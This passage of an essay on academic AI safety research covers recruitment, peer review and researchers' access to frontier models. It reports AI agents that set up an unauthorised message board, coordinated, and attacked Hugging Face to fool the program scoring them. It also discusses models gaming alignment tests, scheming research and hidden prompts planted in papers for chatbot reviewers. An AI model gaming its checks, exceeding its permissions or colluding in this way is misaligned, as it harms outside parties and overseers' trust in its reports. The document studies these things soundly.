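Hendrycks wanted safety research to happen mainly within the machine learning community, rather than have forum writers engage with it from outside. *Pragmatic AI Safety*, which he wrote with Thomas Woodside in 2022, concedes that the conference and citation processes may be "broken". But the people who use them have produced programs that predict how proteins fold and others that beat the best human poker players, and no other community has as good a record on technical AI problems.

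Hendrycks and Woodside also described how the process works. Researchers break a distant goal into small, simplified problems that they can test. They agree on a measurement, usually a shared set of test questions or tasks, so that anyone can see whether a new method beats the old one. Many groups then work on the problem at once, each building on the best result so far, and each has to convince anonymous reviewers that its contribution matters. If researchers can measure a safety problem, they can presumably make progress on it in the same way. Some safety problems may be impossible to measure like this. For example, a system that deceives people only when it is powerful enough to get away with it is hard to represent in a small test.

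*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a paper by Hendrycks, Steinhardt and others, lists problems for this process. They include detecting anomalies (inputs or situations unlike any the system has encountered before), making models honest and finding their hidden abilities. In the *Alignment Newsletter*, Hendrycks said that working on the list would need thousands of researchers and that over a third of the machine learning community should work on safety. He wanted to win researchers over with interesting problems and prestige rather than philosophical arguments. The paper did not use the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and mostly left the danger of human extinction implicit, to avoid putting them off.

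Hendrycks did have extinction in mind. He told the newsletter's readers how each problem related to it; anomaly detection, for instance, might reveal an AI that was deceiving its operators or someone engineering a dangerous microbe. But a researcher who read only the paper could work on anomaly detection for years without hearing the argument about extinction. That would produce useful research, but it would do little to bring many academics to support restraint one day, as Krueger hopes. Paleka gave the opposite advice, that researchers whose work is meant to reduce the risk of extinction should say so in their papers and cite the forum posts they relied on.

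### Whether more recruits would speed up AI

If a third of machine learning researchers took up safety, some of them would probably make AI more powerful by accident. Hendrycks and Woodside call this a capabilities externality. Training a model to understand the world better, for instance, makes it less likely to cause damage by mistake and also better at nearly everything else. They propose that researchers minimize such effects and use measurements to show that a safety method does not also improve general capabilities.

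Hendrycks and Woodside want methods that raise a model's safety score while leaving its general scores about where they were. Researchers can check for this by testing a model with and without the method, on both a safety measure and a range of general tasks. A higher safety score is not enough, because more capable models often do better on safety tests anyway. Suppose a method raises a model's honesty score from 50 to 60, but an ordinary model that is equally good at general tasks also scores 60. Then the method has made the model more capable without improving safety in particular.

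Researchers can apply this rule to a method that changes a model, and a university group can do so on a small model. The rule works less well for other kinds of research. A better understanding of how models work may change no scores at publication and still help someone build a stronger model two years later. A new test of whether AI agents can make long plans gives developers a target. Researchers also choose which general tasks to run, so they could accidentally miss an improvement. The rule is a sensible check before publication, but a paper that passes it could still do harm.

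It also does not cover recruits who later take jobs building models. Paleka thought it was no longer worth worrying that safety programmes draw people into AI, because everyone already knows that AI offers money and status. That seems right for Hendrycks's plan in particular, because he wanted to recruit existing machine learning researchers, many of whom would otherwise have worked on making AI more capable.

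### What persuades machine learning researchers

Two attempts in 2022 to find out what persuades these researchers give Hendrycks's approach some support. Vael Gates's pilot study asked roughly 28 researchers, randomly selected from those who had published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR in 2021, to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. Participants rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, agreed with it and learned from it. Steinhardt's blog series *More Is Different for AI* scored highest on all three. An essay by Ajeya Cotra and a talk by Joe Carlsmith, both popular among effective altruists, scored poorly. Participants wanted to hear from other AI researchers and to see empirical evidence, and many disliked philosophy, speculation and a focus on extinction.

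The study has limits besides its size. The same people went through all eight pieces in a set order, so the earlier ones may have affected how they rated the later ones. One of the best-rated pieces was a talk by Gates. The ratings also don't measure whether anyone changed their mind about the risk. One reader noticed that the two least popular pieces were perhaps the most direct about extinction, so a gentler introduction may please people without telling them about the risk of extinction.

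In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Hobbhahn (2022) described between 100 and 200 conversations, mostly with other doctoral students in Europe. The academics were more open to the subject than he had expected. They took him more seriously when he began with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of seeing what happens inside a model, than when he began with extinction. The few professors he talked to were the most dismissive. Doctoral students and postdocs tended to take papers seriously, including preprints, but not blog posts.

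Gates's volunteers, however, liked a blog series best. The two results may be compatible, because Gates asked people to read the series, whereas Hobbhahn's contacts could ignore what he sent them. Steinhardt, who wrote the series, was also a machine learning professor. So a known academic can probably persuade colleagues with a blog post, while a student or an outsider probably needs at least a preprint. Neither result shows that peer review makes a paper more persuasive.

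Hobbhahn found that even academics who agreed that AI safety was a very big problem rarely changed what they worked on, and some preferred to redescribe their existing work as safety. They knew they could lose publications and jobs by changing subject. Their main concern was often whether they could work on safety and still have an academic career, and he could reassure them a little by pointing to Hendrycks, Steinhardt, Krueger and others who had done so. This is one person's impression of his own conversations, from before ChatGPT came out, but it is fairly direct evidence that university groups can draw in other academics just by existing.

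### Insularity and the state of peer review

Safety researchers who write only for each other also miss criticism. Transformer reports that researchers who study language processing are frustrated with newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do. The researchers complain that the newcomers ignore mainstream conferences and so rediscover existing methods. Hobbhahn, a safety researcher, had a similar experience when academics pointed him to research on interpretability and robustness that he had not known about.

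A more serious worry is that a close community will believe what it expects to find. Transformer quotes a 2025 paper on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues its own goals. The paper compares this research to attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language, when researchers read too much into what the animals did. According to the paper, most claims about scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon.

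Peer review should help with this, but it works poorly in machine learning. Reviewing is compulsory, difficult and unpaid, and overworked academics increasingly hand it to ChatGPT. According to Transformer, the problem was bad enough by late 2025 that ICML added a statement to its rules condemning the practice. The conference also banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers that would make a chatbot review them favourably. An author whose reviewer uses a chatbot waits three months and may get no expert criticism. Gleave added that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference begins, which leaves less reason to submit them.

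Several readers who commented under the Transformer article thought the charge of insularity was unfair. One wrote that most MATS scholars do publish at a main conference, and that the UK government's AI Security Institute had made a big push to involve traditional academics, with a £15 million grant round that could fund only half the projects the institute wanted to support. Another called the criticism a few years out of date, because training programmes now recruit well beyond the old circle, and doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison. They gave little evidence, and the first commenter said that the scholars who don't publish do work that academics find uninteresting, which suggests that a divide remains. But the claim about MATS, if correct, means that Krueger's 2023 complaint no longer describes most people entering the field.

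Mainstream researchers repeat old work too. Paleka describes a dispute over a paper that showed an easy way to beat strong Go programs trained by playing against themselves. A critic pointed out that specialists in multi-agent systems had known about this weakness for decades. The authors replied that most machine learning experts they consulted had expected the attack to fail. Paleka thought the demonstration was new and interesting, but wanted the authors to correct their account of earlier work as soon as possible.

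A specialist from the neighbouring field could have told the authors this before they published, and a university group can often find one in its own department. Researchers can also meet such specialists at conferences, even if they have nothing to present. The forum post *You should go to ML conferences*, written for safety researchers, lists five papers that its author learned something from at conferences and that nobody had linked to on the forum.

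## Choosing research and getting access to models

A group's choice of research depends on which models it can study. Most groups lack frontier access, which is access to the most capable models beyond what ordinary paying users get. This access can include a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), its training process, unreleased versions, and its developer's internal records.

Part of the problem is the cost of training frontier models. According to Transformer, training one in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing. CHAI's first five-year grant would have covered less than 3% of a $200 million training run. Saurabh Bagchi, a Purdue professor, favours doing AI security research in universities but concedes in *Is AI Security Work Best Done In Academia or Industry?* (Communications of the ACM) that training frontier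 models there is "well nigh impossible".

Even a rich university could not buy a model that a company had not released, and some safety questions are about what the company did. For example, Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies publish their models' scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game those tests. Finding out would require examining the training.

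### What METR learned from company records

Two investigations in 2026 by METR, the independent organisation that Benton joined, show how much an investigation can depend on company data. The first examined the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had been testing agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board the agents had set up without permission.

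METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had accidentally been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Hugging Face could presumably have detected the break-in from its own records, but not the reason for it. A professor could not have rerun the whole test either, because one of the models was internal to OpenAI.

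In the second investigation, METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined staffing, computing and the performance of released and unreleased models. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. An outsider could have tracked the released models but would have had little basis for separating the effect of AI assistance from that of more staff or computing.

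METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Someone with only the public report would have had trouble settling this important disagreement.

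These cases are good evidence that some urgent questions can't be answered without company records. They are weaker evidence that only company staff can answer them, since three visitors who had permission did most of the first investigation in under a week on site. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough outside investigation needs the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar incidents. University groups don't get this access by default.

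Working at an AI company does not guarantee access to frontier models. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study state-of-the-art models. Transformer added that access varies within companies, and that some employees report having little more than academics do. A student who turns down a doctorate to get frontier access should therefore ask how much access the particular job provides.

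### What university groups have found with less

Researchers can study some questions without access to a model. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell wrote with Dragan, Abbeel and Russell while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley, describes a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The four researchers showed that a person who knows the robot is learning may do better to perform the task less efficiently and make the goal clearer. Earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning had assumed that the person would do the task as well as possible.

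*The Off-Switch Game* analyzes whether a robot would let a person turn it off. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person, *u*, it does not know. Acting at once has an expected value of E[*u*], and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot waits, a person who knows *u* will allow the action when *u* is positive and switch the robot off otherwise, so waiting is worth E[max(*u*, 0)], which is never less than either alternative. With a 70% chance that *u* is 10 and a 30% chance that it is −10, acting is worth 4 and waiting is worth 7. The advantage disappears when the robot is certain about *u*, and waiting can be the worse choice if the person makes mistakes.

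Theory can establish this for every possible *u*, which no experiment could do, but it can't show that any real system reasons this way. Companies adopted the broader idea of inferring people's preferences from their choices, but they do not seem to train their assistants by solving the Berkeley game. Their standard method, in which people compare a model's answers, came largely from researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind.

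Krueger's group studied systems small enough to train from scratch. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), his doctoral student Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, still dodging obstacles skilfully. It had learned to play well but had learned the wrong goal. Placing the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels made this failure much less common.

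A proof could have shown that such a failure was possible, but only an experiment could show it arising from ordinary training. Shah and others at DeepMind published further examples the same year, including one in a large language model, so company researchers quickly took up the problem. The coin experiment cannot show how often this failure occurs in a frontier model, whose developers use far more varied training data and have far more complicated goals.

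The next level of access is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, inspect and retrain. Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Steinhardt used several in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They wanted to find out what a model treats as true without relying on what it writes. They took a yes-or-no question, turned it into two opposite statements, and recorded the model's internal activity as it read each one. They then trained a simple classifier on this activity to give each statement a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for one and *p*⁻ for the other, by minimising

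(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for opposite statements. The second term stops the classifier from answering 50% to everything. The researchers didn't need to label which statements were true. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the classifier was about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than asking the model directly, and it stayed accurate when the researchers prompted the model to give wrong answers.

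Paying to use a closed model would not have been enough for this, because customers can't see the model's internal activity. Companies also took an interest in this work. Burns later joined OpenAI, and in 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind tested the method and found a serious flaw. When they added an irrelevant random word to the statements, the classifier often detected the word instead of the truth. The method finds the most prominent difference in the model's internal activity, which may not be the difference between true and false statements.

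Paid use gives researchers shallower access than open weights do, but the models are usually stronger and are the ones most people talk to. Myra Cheng, a Stanford doctoral student, and colleagues needed this kind of access for a 2025 study of sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to flatter its user. They tested 11 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering replies about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right, were less willing to repair the relationship, and trusted the flattering model more.

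If the team had used only open-weight models, it could not have known whether the leading commercial products behaved this way. It still could not measure how often real users ask for such advice, because that requires company logs. It is hard to say whether the study changed anything at the companies, because OpenAI had already withdrawn an overly flattering version of its GPT-4o model that April.

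None of these four projects clearly changed how a company trains its models, but they were hand-picked and are not a fair sample. Company researchers seem more willing to adopt a university group's question than its method, which is a reason for a group to choose questions that others can test on larger systems.

In 2021, a reader asked Krueger what a professor should do in a field where good research needs a lot of computing. He said he was more optimistic than most people about toy problems, and that scaling laws could help. Scaling laws describe regular patterns in how models change as they grow, so a group can test several small models and project the trend. This works best when the behaviour changes smoothly. Testing one small agent at a time probably could not have predicted a message board with 1,200 agents on it.

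A well-defined problem is not necessarily suited to universities. In the discussion under *The role of academia in AI safety*, someone suggested that academics were better at solving well-defined problems. Byrnes pointed to mechanistic interpretability, which he thought had been well defined for at least two years, yet a disproportionate share of the progress had come from Chris Olah and collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic. Another reader replied that SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's outputs, had come from academia. Byrnes wanted people to decide project by project, which seems right.

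### What the paper counts miss

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared six American universities with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They collected papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used a language model to help pick out those on safety and reliability. Except in the first row of the table, a paper with authors from several institutions is divided among those institutions.

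| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers, undivided | 795 | 383 |
| All generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Share of those on safety and reliability | 12% | 16% |
| Average citations per generative AI paper | 22 | 78 |
| Papers on misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Papers on persuasion, sycophancy and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 |

Universities published about twice as many safety papers as the companies, but researchers cited the companies' work far more. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. But citations measure attention, and a paper about a famous product will attract attention whether or not the research is better.

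The figures cover six universities, but not Cambridge or Montreal, where Krueger has worked, and they exclude nonprofits. The data also seem to omit a widely used OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, so the companies' lead is probably larger than the table shows. No one can count the research that companies don't publish, but Strauss and colleagues found signs that companies' public research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind.

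The category is also broad enough to include bias, privacy and factual mistakes, so the count by Strauss and colleagues doesn't show how many academics work on the dangers that worry Krueger. They think companies pay too much attention to existential risk and too little to harm from products already in use. One commenter on the forum post *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* expected most new academic work to have more immediate aims, such as stopping chatbots from explaining how to make bombs, because the main conferences look for either a working method or an explanation of something already observed. Another guessed that only 0.05% of the new work would be critical for alignment, but thought this could still exceed what the small safety community produces because academia is so large.

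Academia's size was also the basis of Gavin Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020). Leech, then a doctoral student, estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and asked how much of their work helped with long-term safety by accident. He calculated the relevant share as

(*C* × *CS* × *SL*) + (*S* × *SL*),

where *C* and *S* are the shares of research on capabilities and on short-term safety, *CS* is the part of capabilities research that also helps short-term safety, and *SL* is the part of short-term safety research that also helps in the long term. He then assumed that this work was 80% less effective than work aimed directly at the problem.

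In an invented example where *C* is 90% and the other three are each 10%, the relevant share is 1.9%. Out of 90,000 academics, that is 1,710 people, or 342 after Leech's discount. At the time, he counted 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, 37 of them full-time. But one reader thought that not knowing about the larger problem might make academic work 10% to 98% less useful. A 98% discount would leave 34 people instead of 342.

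Other readers also wanted a bigger discount. One noted that Leech's list of nine useful academic ideas covered two decades, and named two ideas from the safety community in the previous year alone that seemed more important. Leech concluded that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". He had deliberately left out CHAI and similar centres, so his estimate is about academics who were not trying to work on AI safety. If it is even roughly right, a professor might achieve a lot by persuading some of them to try.

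### Ways to get access

Open-weight models are the obvious place to start, because a group can study them without permission and no company reviews the results. Bagchi points out that retraining one for a new purpose costs much less than training one from scratch. But groups depend on companies to keep releasing these models, which come without records of how people use them.

Larger experiments need shared computing. Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety opened a free cluster for safety researchers in 2023 with 256 high-end Nvidia chips. Isambard-AI, a British national machine at the University of Bristol, opened in 2025 with 5,448. Either is enough for serious work on open-weight models, though both have far fewer chips than the 100,000 or more that a frontier model needs. Whoever runs the cluster decides which projects get time on it, but doesn't normally control what the researchers publish.

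Companies also give researchers credits to use their models. OpenAI's researcher programme has offered up to $1,000 per project, which is enough to ask a model a few thousand questions but not to run large teams of agents. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free credits in the Hugging Face investigation, 400 times that limit. METR takes no payment for such assessments, but it has received access and credits from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A group that relies on credits should expect to lose them if the company loses interest, and would be wise to plan a thesis that the student could finish without them.

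A joint appointment with a company can give a professor much more computing, data and pay. Bagchi calls this route narrow and getting narrower, because people affiliated with a company often aren't free to discuss weaknesses in its products. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly few papers written jointly by the universities and companies they studied. They also say that academic partnerships usually limit access tightly and require the company's approval to publish.

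Students can go to AI companies in their professors' place. An internship may let a student work on internal models for a few months, but the company owns the data, and the student may come back with results that can't go into a thesis. Anthropic's fellowship avoids some of these problems. For its 2026 groups, it advertised four months of work at $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing, with a public paper as the usual aim. But fellows mostly use open-weight models and publicly available services, so they get money and mentors rather than access to internal models. A good fellow may also get a job offer, so the professor may lose a student.

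Government institutes can sometimes test models before release, under agreements with the companies. Britain's AI Security Institute does this and also funds academics, but its grants do not include this access. A researcher who joins the institute for a year might get access, but would have to follow its secrecy rules and priorities.

Much deeper access became possible for at least one organisation in October 2026, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Dmytro Sizov's Ukrainian-language article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (2026) describes the terms. Six researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can remove information in categories fixed in advance, such as customer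 data and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

These terms are better than METR's earlier ones. For METR's study of research speed, Anthropic could remove anything not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. OpenAI set the scope of the Hugging Face investigation and let METR quote only 30 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, although METR's private report had more than 100.

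Removals like these would be especially awkward for a university group, because a doctoral thesis has to rest on evidence that examiners and other researchers can check. Relying on a company for access can also affect judgment. METR wrote that it was aware while drafting and editing that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. It said this influenced some of its judgment calls, though it stood by its conclusions. A professor whose future students need the same company's data would feel at least as much pressure.

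Even so, METR said in May 2026 that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and questions that were too coarse. Many university researchers know how to design surveys. If companies published their methods in enough detail, a university group could do some of this checking without special access.

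Legal protection would let outsiders test models without needing a company's approval. Many terms of service forbid testing that safety research requires, and a company can close the account of anyone who does it. Under the European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories should give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models and should not retaliate against good-faith testing.

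Strauss and colleagues propose going further by opening up records of how people use AI products. Verified academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Researchers and companies would both have some protection from lawsuits. Cheng's team could have used these records to check how often chatbots flatter real users, without a company choosing the team or approving its paper. The records would not have explained the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents involved were in an internal test and had no users.
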